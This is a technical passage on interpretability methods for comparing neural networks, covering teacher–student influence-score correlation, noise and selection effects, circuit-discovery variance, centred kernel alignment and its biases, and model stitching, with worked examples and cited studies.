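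The rows that divide by the sum also help separate the score's two factors, similarity and influence. Each network's influence scores then add up to 1, so the typical score among GPT-2's 156 components is under 0.01. The gaps between influence scores almost vanish, and the alignment score comes close to the average similarity alone. With nearest-neighbour matching, switching from this to the standard rescaling lowers the score by 0.07 for the GPT-2 pair, 0.03 for Llama and 0.02 for BERT. These drops roughly measure how much influence differs between the networks in each pair. The difference is largest for the GPT-2 pair and about the same for the other two. BERT therefore ranks last because its activations are less similar, even though its components' influence scores match fairly well.

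To save computation on large models, Haskins and Adams suggest matching only the $K$ most influential components. This would also remove most of the idle pairs, but the result would then depend on $K$. In the invented example, the score is 0.19 for the top 10 pairs, 0.57 for the top 20, 0.80 for the top 50 and 0.90 for all 144. A cut-off also brings back the question of which network's ranking to use. One alternative is to weight each pair by the larger of its two influence scores, which needs no cut-off and gives 0.19 here, but the weights are noisy and one dominant component could determine the whole result.

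### How noise limits agreement

Even a perfect copy of the teacher would not reach a correlation of 1, because researchers estimate influence from a limited number of prompts. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between heads. If the noise in the two networks is independent, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}.$$

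If the influence scores have a reliability of 0.80 for the teacher and 0.60 for the student, the highest correlation to expect between them is 0.69. A researcher can estimate reliability by computing the scores separately on two halves of the prompts and correlating the two sets of scores across heads. If the halves correlate at $h$, the scores from all the prompts have a reliability of $2h/(1+h)$.

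Selection makes this worse. Removing the low-scoring heads reduces the real differences between heads but leaves the noise. Le and Schmidt give a formula for the case where the noise is the same size for everyone:

$$\rho_{\text{selected}}=1-\frac{1-\rho_{\text{all}}}{u^2}.$$

When $u=0.41$, a reliability of 0.90 over all heads falls to 0.41 among the selected heads, provided the researcher did not select them using the noisy scores themselves. If reliability falls this far in both networks, their scores on these heads would correlate at only about 0.41 even if the true influences were identical. Reliability must therefore be measured on the same heads as the correlation it is used to interpret.

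Noise can also change a circuit because each component or connection is either in or out. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores vary from one input to the next even when researchers measure them by exact intervention. It argues that small fluctuations turn into different circuits when researchers average the scores over a finite dataset and then apply a cut-off, as any search for a sparse circuit must. The exact measurements covered only GPT-2 small, on the indirect object and greater-than tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that a common search method, EAP-IG, finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. In the paper's tests, its own method, CEAP, was at least as stable as EAP-IG.

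Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how much circuits differ within a single model. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in an indirect object sentence or replacing names with letters. For each variant they used EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge (a connection between two components), and kept the top 5 per cent of edges. They compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average overlap between variants of the same task that differ in one respect ranged from 0.30 to 0.66.

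For scale, two random sets of 5 per cent of the edges overlap at 0.026. When Rai and colleagues ran the search on two separate halves of the prompts for one variant, the resulting circuits overlapped at 0.58. An overlap of 0.45 between variants is therefore close to what the method produces when the task is unchanged. 0.58 is a much better reference point than 1, though it is not a strict ceiling, because the halves contain fewer prompts and some pairs of variants overlapped at more than 0.80.

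Rai and colleagues then tested whether a circuit found on one variant also works on another. Among 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. The median overlap was 0.54 when circuits transferred both ways, 0.55 when they transferred one way and 0.45 when they did not transfer. Overlap was lowest where transfer failed completely, but it did not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer.

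Low overlap can also occur when the mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. They varied only how common the copied words were, and repeated each extraction three times with fresh prompts. Depending on the model, circuits for words in the same frequency band had overlaps of 0.385 to 0.795, and circuits for words in different bands had overlaps of 0.366 to 0.763. Within each model, the same-band and different-band overlaps differed by at most 0.032.

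Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit helped the other bands almost as much, with 81 to 97 per cent of the benefit carrying over. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the band-specific edges appeared in all three extractions, compared with 57 to 82 per cent of the edges common to every band. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules on different cues. The circuits in these models differed in function as well as structure.

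A teacher's circuit and a student's circuit with an overlap of 0.4 may therefore differ no more than two circuits extracted from the same network. The only way to find out is to repeat the search within each network and compare the results.

### What to report

A comparison of influence scores should report the correlation over all pairs and over the selected pairs, with the number of pairs in each. Corrections for range restriction are not a safe substitute, because they are correct only for a distribution that influence scores do not have. A scatter plot and the correlation without the one or two heads with the largest scores will show whether the result depends on a few points. A comparison that uses an average, such as the alignment score, should similarly report it both overall and for the active pairs.

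Researchers need to describe the selection rule in the same detail, including which network they used to rank the heads, what score they used, and whether they fixed the cut-off before seeing the results. For example, *What Survives Distillation?* limited its search for name movers to the top 20 candidates in DistilGPT-2, and that limit should be reported with the finding. If there was no strong reason to choose a particular cut-off $K$, plotting the result against $K$ is more informative than reporting it for a single value.

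Heads should also be selected on different prompts from those used to measure them, because the highest scores are partly due to chance. With a reliability of 0.70, a head that scores 2 standard deviations above the mean will on average score only 1.4 above it on new prompts. Choosing heads on one half of the prompts and correlating scores on the other half removes this bias. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly chose the cut-off for their circuits on training and validation prompts and reported results on separate test prompts.

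The overlap between two top-$K$ lists should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If each list contains $K$ of $n$ matched pairs, unrelated networks share $K^2/n$ pairs on average. Suppose each of DistilGPT-2's 72 heads has its own partner in GPT-2, and the researcher compares the ten most influential heads in each network. Chance alone gives 1.4 shared heads on average. Three or more occur 14 per cent of the time and four or more only 3 per cent, so four shared heads would look like evidence of a common circuit. But if the influential heads of both networks are all in the last third of the layers, they come from only 24 pairs, and chance gives 4.2 shared heads on average. The random lists used for comparison should therefore contain the same number of heads from each layer as the real ones.

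## Comparing representations without pairing components

Only component-by-component comparisons require matching heads and choosing which pairs to count. Representational similarity compares whole layers instead. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs and, for each network separately, tabulates how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of inputs. Both tables have one row and one column per input, however many heads or units the networks have, so the researcher can compare them entry by entry. The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) for comparing neural networks. CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange the inputs, but does not identify which components produced those arrangements.

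### Linear CKA for three inputs

Suppose the inputs are the words "cat", "dog" and "car", and the layer has two units in network A and one in network B. The activations, one row per word, are

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}5\\5\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Gram matrix contains the dot product of every pair of rows:

$$XX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}10&8&3\\8&8&2\\3&2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad YY^\top=\begin{pmatrix}25&25&10\\25&25&10\\10&10&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

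Every entry for B is large and positive, mainly because its unit is active for all three words. Centring removes this shared part. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole table. (Subtracting each unit's average activation at the start gives the same result.) The centred tables are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-2\\1&1&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

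The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up, and divides by $(n-1)^2$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. Here it is $18/4=4.5$. HSIC grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by the geometric mean of each table's HSIC with itself, and the factor $(n-1)^2$ cancels:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{18}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{36}}=0.95.$$

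CKA is the cosine between two centred similarity tables. Network B has the same activation for "cat" and "dog", so unlike network A, it can't distinguish them. Their CKA score is still 0.95 because both networks separate the animals from the car, which is the largest difference in either table.

With centred activations, $\sum K_{ij}L_{ij}$ can also be written in terms of units as $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of A and every unit of B. In the example, these dot products are 3 and 3, so the sum is $9+9=18$. Because CKA uses all possible pairs of units, it doesn't require matching units between the networks.

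### What the score ignores

If $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, then $(XQ)(XQ)^\top=XX^\top$, so rotating one network's activations leaves its table unchanged. Reordering units is a special case. The free rotation of the residual stream, which rules out comparing two networks coordinate by coordinate, therefore doesn't affect CKA. Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't affect it either, because the score is normalised. CKA can be computed for networks with different numbers of units, since both tables are $n\times n$.

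CKA changes when one direction is stretched more than another, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They prove that if a measure is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation, it gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as inputs. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is such a measure. It finds weighted sums of units in each network that correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. In the three-word example, any centred pattern over the three words is a weighted sum of A's two units, so CCA gives a perfect score whatever B's activations are, as long as they vary.

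CCA and CKA also differ in how they weight directions. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal directions of the two tables and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ the variances along them. With $p$ the smaller number of units,

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

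Every direction counts equally in CCA, while in CKA each counts in proportion to its variance in both networks.

Procrustes distance lies between the two. It measures the gap that remains after rotating one network's activations as close as possible to the other's. If the activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ are centred and scaled to Frobenius norm 1, the squared distance is $2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$, which ranges from 0 to 2. Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

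Suppose two networks each vary in 100 directions. One direction, with variance 30, is common to both. The other 99 have variance 1 each and are unrelated across the networks. With plenty of inputs, the scores are:

| Measure | Score here | Identical networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.90 | 1 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 1.53 | 0 |

The shared direction accounts for 23 per cent of the variance in each network, yet CKA comes close to its maximum.

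A fourth measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest inputs that are the same in both networks. It depends only on which inputs are closest, so, as *From Plato to Aristotle* points out, a nonlinear change to all the distances that keeps their order can lower CKA without changing any input's nearest neighbours.

### Too few inputs

The 0.95 in the three-word example is less impressive once we know what chance would give. If we shuffle the words for network B, so that its odd one out is "cat" or "dog" instead of "car", CKA is 0.47. The average over all the shuffles is 0.63. In general, this average is exactly

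$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A\,d_B}}{n-1},\qquad d=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $d$, the effective dimension, measures how many directions the variance is spread over. Chance similarity is therefore high whenever the activations spread over many directions and the inputs are few.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the biased centered kernel alignment (CKA) score for pure noise. For two layers of equal width $P$ and $n$ inputs, the approximation reduces to $P/(P+n+1)$. At GPT-2's width of 768, unrelated noise scores 0.88 with 100 inputs, 0.43 with 1,000 and 0.07 with 10,000. For activations with an effective dimension of 20, the chance score is about 0.20 with 100 inputs.

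Murphy and colleagues also compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer corresponded to the images lowered CKA only slightly. A debiased version of CKA was around zero for the shuffled scans and small but positive in early visual areas for the correctly ordered ones.

The debiased version removes the diagonal of each table, where each input meets itself. Those entries are large in both networks whether or not the networks have anything in common. The rest of the table needs a slightly different centring:

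$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{lj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m}K_{lm}\qquad(i\neq j),$$

where $K$ is now the Gram matrix with its diagonal set to zero. The result can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and it requires at least four inputs. It works well in practice. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applied it to layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units with 25,000 inputs, and shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054.

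Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) traces the bias that remains after correction to the last step, which divides by the square root of a product of estimates. Xiong and colleagues instead study the distance between the two centred tables, which has an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error shrinks as inputs and neurons are added, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. However, the distance isn't normalised, so it also reflects how large each network's activations are. For two language models, whose units can all be recorded, debiased CKA on enough inputs is probably adequate.

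The number of inputs needed depends on the measure. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models stabilized with about 10,000 images, while a variant that mainly counts close pairs of inputs needed 30,000. Circuit studies often use only a few hundred prompts.

### Changing the score without changing the function

More data does not help with CKA's bias towards large directions. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of activations and made a copy in which a small group of inputs had moved far away from the rest. If the group is a share $\rho$ of the inputs, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

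$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\text{mean of the group}\rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length}}\cdot\sqrt d$$

as the distance grows. For one input in 10,000, with typical length and $d=20$, this is about 0.0004. The other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to each other.

They then tried this on the last hidden layer of an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs. CKA fell quickly towards 0 when they moved one whole class further from the others without crossing any boundary between classes. A single linear classifier could still label both versions with over 90 per cent accuracy.

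Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to keep its original outputs while pushing the CKA between its own layers towards a chosen pattern. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent in the original network, 85.5 per cent after they maximised the similarity between all its layers, and 85.4 per cent after they minimised it. They could even make the table of layer similarities look like a Christmas tree or a carrot while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When they raised the similarity between layers, some images of a single class moved away from all the others, much as the theorem suggests.

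Ordinary training doesn't search for such solutions, and Davari and colleagues say that they may never arise in many applications. But the retraining used a distillation loss, so the experiment shows directly that matching outputs puts little constraint on CKA. Developers can also train a student to raise its CKA with the teacher, and a high score is then weak evidence of anything else. Outliers also arise without manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA between the late layers of large networks. Researchers can check for this by recomputing CKA without the inputs that have the longest activation vectors.

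### Do the measures track behaviour?

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity measures respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to judge the sentiment of film reviews from what was left. With each measure, they compared the distance between the original and reduced layers with a baseline, the distance between BERT models trained from different seeds. CKA distance did not exceed the baseline until 97 per cent of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, with chance at 50. Procrustes distance exceeded it at about 85 per cent, with accuracy at 70, and a weighted form of CCA at about 55 per cent, with accuracy at 75.

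CCA did worse on the opposite test. Given two BERT models with different seeds, it rated layer 7 of one model as less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any other layer of its own model. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model.

Ding and colleagues then collected many versions of each network and computed the rank correlation between each version's distance from the best-performing version and the difference in their performance. The last three rows are for models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested on unusual sentences.

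| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

All three measures do well when the versions differ by many layers or by large deletions, but badly when the networks share an architecture and differ only in how they handle a particular kind of input. This last kind of difference is closer to what a comparison of circuits needs to detect.

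*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and six tests covering images, language and graphs. No measure was best in every case. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

One test comes close to comparing mechanisms. It uses groups of models whose training data contained a planted cue to the correct label, with the cue's reliability varying between groups. A good measure should rate models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for one image classifier but only 0.38 for BERT on film reviews, where the neighbour-based measures scored 0.64. CKA had the best overall record on language, but here it did poorly at detecting that models relied on different features. The tests used only the last hidden layer, so earlier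 layers might show the difference more clearly.

### What survives calibration

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the most prominent claim based on these measures, holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between image and text models. Gröger and colleagues retested it by shuffling the inputs, as in the null baseline for heads. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images and took the highest score over all pairs of layers.

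Calibration lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA showed no systematic increase with size. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. The chance level of this overlap is $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, and does not depend on the networks' width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between inputs.

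The conclusion is more secure for neighbour overlap than for overall geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that for one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibrating the maximum over layers changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. At a fixed depth (the middle or last layer), the calibrated trend kept its original sign. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges. Neighbour overlap, however, depends on the size of the test set. With more inputs and the same $k$, the nearest neighbours are closer together and the test is stricter, so a fall in overlap doesn't necessarily mean the networks share less.

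Any two competent language models should score higher on matched inputs than on shuffled ones, because both respond to the same text. Scoring above the shuffled baseline is therefore weak evidence that a student has kept something specific to its teacher. Stronger evidence requires another baseline, such as comparing the teacher with a model of the student's size trained on the same data without the teacher. If that model scores as high as the student, the similarity comes from the data and the task.

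### Same representation, different circuit

Even a perfect, calibrated similarity score measures only what is present in a layer. Suppose two networks have identical residual streams after layer 8 on indirect object sentences, and both streams contain the correct name. A head in layer 9 of network A copies the name to the output, but no later component in network B reads it. CKA at layer 8 is 1, but only A answers correctly.

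Different computations can also produce the same representation. One network might find "Mary" by suppressing the name that occurs twice, and another by looking for the name that occurs once. If both end up with "Mary" in the residual stream, comparing them at that depth cannot distinguish the two methods. Comparing them at an earlier layer might, but only if the intermediate results account for enough of the variance to affect the score.

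Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one left untrained. The early layers had fairly high CKA with each other, although their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the result depends on the set-up. Similarly, *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that high CKA between successive layers does not prove that the later layer merely passes its input along.

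Low CKA is no better as evidence of different mechanisms. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks trained on the same task clustered by architecture under both CKA and a form of CCA. A student could therefore score low just because its architecture differs from the teacher's.

The score depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If the prompts come from several templates, differences between templates may account for most of the variance, and two networks will then score high simply because both distinguish the templates. This is the case in the numerical example with one large shared direction, where the template corresponds to the direction of variance 30. If the prompts share a single template and differ only in the names, the score will depend on how the networks represent names.

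### CKA on single heads

A researcher can also apply CKA to the output of one head in each network. Unlike cosine similarity, CKA is unaffected when the two residual streams use different coordinates. The comparison should use the head's full output, $AXW_VW_O$. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between $W_V$ and $W_O$ would change the shorter vector $AXW_V$, and CKA with it, without changing what the head does.

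CKA also handles a head that has split in two, because each half writes a scaled copy of the original output and so has a CKA of 1 with it. Mergers are as hard to detect with CKA as with cosines. If a student head writes the outputs of two unrelated teacher heads into separate directions, with equal variance and equal effective dimension, its CKA with each teacher head is again 0.71.

More seriously, CKA ignores signs, because flipping the sign of a head's output leaves its table unchanged. A name mover and a negative name mover could therefore look like a perfect match, as with attention patterns.

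Using CKA to compare individual heads brings back the pairing problem. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 have $144\times72=10{,}368$ pairs of heads, each with its own chance level, and the researcher again has to choose a matching rule and correct for taking the best of many candidates. Summing the outputs of several heads before computing CKA reduces the number of comparisons, but the researcher then has to decide which heads to group. Only grouping all the heads in a layer avoids that decision, and the resulting score cannot show which head performs the computation.

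### Finding corresponding depths

CKA is most useful for finding which layers of two networks correspond. It requires only running both networks on the same inputs, with no training or ablation. Kornblith and colleagues compared CKA with other similarity measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether each measure rated the layer at the same depth in another network as the most similar. CKA did so 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and the versions of CCA between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent.

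CKA was also informative for networks of different depths. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network deeper, CKA indicated that the new layers fitted in between the old ones. In a network eight times the original depth, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last layer. Probes trained on each layer confirmed this, as their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

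CKA has less of an advantage in transformers, where all the measures that Kornblith and colleagues tried were reasonably good at matching layers. Residual connections also make neighbouring layers look alike, because each layer adds its output to a running sum. In an image network with residual connections, the running sums at different depths resembled each other, but the activations inside the blocks did not resemble the sums. Comparing each layer's output as well as the running sum guards against mistaking what is carried over from earlier layers for a match.

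Comparing each of DistilGPT-2's 6 layers with each of GPT-2's 12 takes 72 scores. If these scores narrow a DistilGPT-2 layer's counterpart down to two GPT-2 layers, the search for one head's counterpart has 24 candidates instead of 144, which also lowers the best score expected by chance. Limiting the search this way would be safer if the same two layers scored best under both CKA and Procrustes distance, since the two measures weight high-variance directions differently.

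## Translating one network's activations into the other's

CKA can show that two layers arrange their inputs similarly, but not whether one network could use the other's activations. Model stitching tests this by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map. Crosscoders instead learn a single set of features that describes both networks. Neither method requires pairing the networks' heads, because both work on all the activations at a chosen depth.

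### Joining two half-networks

To stitch network A to network B, a researcher goes through five steps:

1. Freeze the weights of both networks.
2. Cut A after layer $i$ and keep the part before the cut, the sender. Cut B after layer $j$ and keep the part after the cut, the receiver.
3. Insert a map $T$ that turns A's activations into vectors of B's width. In a transformer, $T$ acts on each token's vector separately, so it cannot move information between positions.
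4. Train $T$ and nothing else.
5. Measure the loss of the joined network on new data and compare it with B's own loss.

With $A_{\le i}$ the sender, $B_{>j}$ the receiver and $\mathcal L$ the loss, the stitching penalty is

$$\text{penalty}=\mathcal L\bigl(B_{>j}\circ T\circ A_{\le i}\bigr)-\mathcal L(B).$$

Papers on classifiers often report relative accuracy instead, the joined network's accuracy divided by B's.

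Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method for image networks in 2015, and two groups turned it into a general measure of similarity in 2021. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched networks that differed in random seed, width, amount of training or training objective. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik and colleagues distinguished two ways to train the map. Task-loss matching trains it to make the joined network perform well, while direct matching trains it to reproduce B's activations at the cut. Both groups found that networks trained on the same task under different settings stitch together with little loss in performance, and many researchers took this to mean that successful networks arrive at similar representations.

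### How much the map may do

A low penalty is less informative when the map is more flexible. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 both have residual streams of width 768. The table gives the number of free parameters in a map between them, excluding the constant shift that researchers usually add.

| Map | Free values | What a low penalty shows |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | none, only an order | Single coordinates correspond |
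| Rotation or reflection | 294,528 | A has the geometry that B's later layers need |
| Linear, rank 10 | 15,260 | Ten directions are enough, and A contains them |
| Linear, full rank | 589,824 | A contains what B's later layers need in linear form |

A rotation undoes the change of coordinates that leaves a transformer's output unchanged once the normalisation gains are absorbed into the weights. A full linear map can also amplify weak signals. Suppose network A represents the correct name in a direction with a ten-thousandth of the variance of a typical direction. The map can multiply that direction by 100, which gives network B a clear signal of the name even if A's later layers do not use it. *NinaXander* (2026) therefore scores how well two representations agree separately from how well one can be recovered from the other.

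### Stitching colour into shape

In *Model Stitching* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues obtained high accuracy even when they joined late layers of one image network to much earlier layers of another. This was an early warning about the measure, which they still considered meaningful. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu tested that belief with networks whose information they controlled.

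One experiment used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify them by colour, from images in which the digit was random, and another by digit, from images in which the colour was random. The colour network was then stitched into the digit network, using images in which every digit had its own colour. At all five cuts, the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

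The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a sender trained on plain coloured images and a receiver trained on grey digits, and they trained and tested the map on images with no digits. The joined network scored 100 per cent at every cut, compared with 99.0 per cent for the receiver on its own digits. They also ran a test without a sender, in which they drew ten random vectors, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and fed these through the map into a digit network. It classified them as well as it classified real digits.

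They repeated the test with larger networks. The columns show where the map enters the receiver, and the figures are percentages of correct answers. The "stylised" network was trained on photographs with altered textures, which forces a network to rely on shape.

| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
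| Noise into photographs | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Photographs into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Photographs into stylised | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised into photographs | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The birdsong result is the most striking, but the noise results are stronger evidence. In the birdsong case, the translated activations beat the receiver's own score only at the final classifier, which is linear. A linear map followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so this success shows only that the sender separates its own classes. In the noise experiments, the receiver still had several layers to run after the translation.

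A small example shows why such stitches work. Suppose the colour network represents red as $(1,0)$ and green as $(0,1)$, while the digit network represents a zero as $(2,1)$ and a one as $(0,3)$. If every zero in the stitching data is red and every one is green, the map

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

sends red to exactly what the receiver expects for a zero, and green to what it expects for a one. More generally, let $a_k$ be the centre of class $k$ in the sender and $b_k$ its centre in the receiver. If no sender centre is a weighted average of the others (allowing negative weights), there is always a linear map with a shift $c$ such that

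$$a_kM+c=b_k\quad\text{for every }k.$$

Ten random points in a space of nine or more dimensions almost always satisfy this condition. Fitting the map then requires only labels that specify where each cluster should go. Smith and colleagues confirmed this by stitching a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the clusters overlap.

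Limiting the map's rank does not prevent this, because a map of rank nine can place ten centres anywhere. Even a rotation can do it if the centres are all equally far apart, with the same spacing in both networks. The map has less freedom when the networks predict text, because GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, far too many for a map on 768 coordinates to place arbitrarily. But a map trained only on indirect object sentences with twenty names would have the same freedom as in the digit experiments. It is therefore safer to train the map on general text and then measure the penalty on the task.

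### Matching activations instead of answers

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that task-loss matching fails an even simpler test. They trained ten copies of a ResNet and ten of a small vision transformer from different random starts. They stitched each network to itself at every pair of layers and checked whether each layer was most similar to itself. They also checked whether each layer was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another copy.

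| Measure | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Other copy, ResNet | Other copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task loss | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

In the transformers, when similarity was measured with a task-trained map, a layer came out more similar to some other layer than to itself about three times out of four. Task training started from the directly matched map, which passes this test, so the training made the comparison worse.

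Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the map was producing activations that never occur in the receiver's normal use but happen to trigger the right answer. They trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its usual activations from unusual ones. With task-trained maps, the detectors usually separated the stitched activations from real ones, often perfectly, even though the joined networks classified well. Direct matching reached high accuracy only where the stitched activations looked normal.

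Direct matching also makes failures easier to interpret than task-trained stitching does. The best linear map has an exact least-squares solution, so a poor fit cannot be due to a failed search. When a task-trained stitch fails, Balogh and Jelasity regard this as evidence that the two layers differ in function, but Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a good map.

The table also shows a limit of direct matching that matters for language models. Between separately trained transformers, it found the corresponding layer 11.9 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Direct matching is a more trustworthy test of whether B can use A's activations, but a poor way to find out which layers correspond.

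*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that task-loss matching is too forgiving and direct matching too strict. Direct matching penalizes every mismatch with B's activations, even in directions that don't affect B's later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the map so that the joined network reproduces B's activations at every layer from the cut to the second-to-last.

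According to the paper's later version, the failures that Smith and colleagues found come from invariances, which are changes in the input that a network ignores. A digit network represents a red 7 and a green 7 in much the same way, whereas a colour network does not. In ordinary stitching data, colour and digit always match, so this difference stays hidden. A researcher can reveal it by testing the joined network on images where they conflict. The equivalent for the indirect object task is to test on sentences where simple shortcuts, such as always choosing the first name, give the wrong answer.

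Controls help to show how much of a stitched network's performance comes from the map itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure this unwanted learning. For a student, the stricter control is again a network of the same size trained without the teacher. Without such controls, even an improvement in performance is hard to interpret. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that stitched combinations of large vision models consistently outperformed the baseline, and attributes this to the models' complementary knowledge. But Smith and colleagues also saw accuracy rise when they stitched a network to itself, which adds no complementary knowledge.

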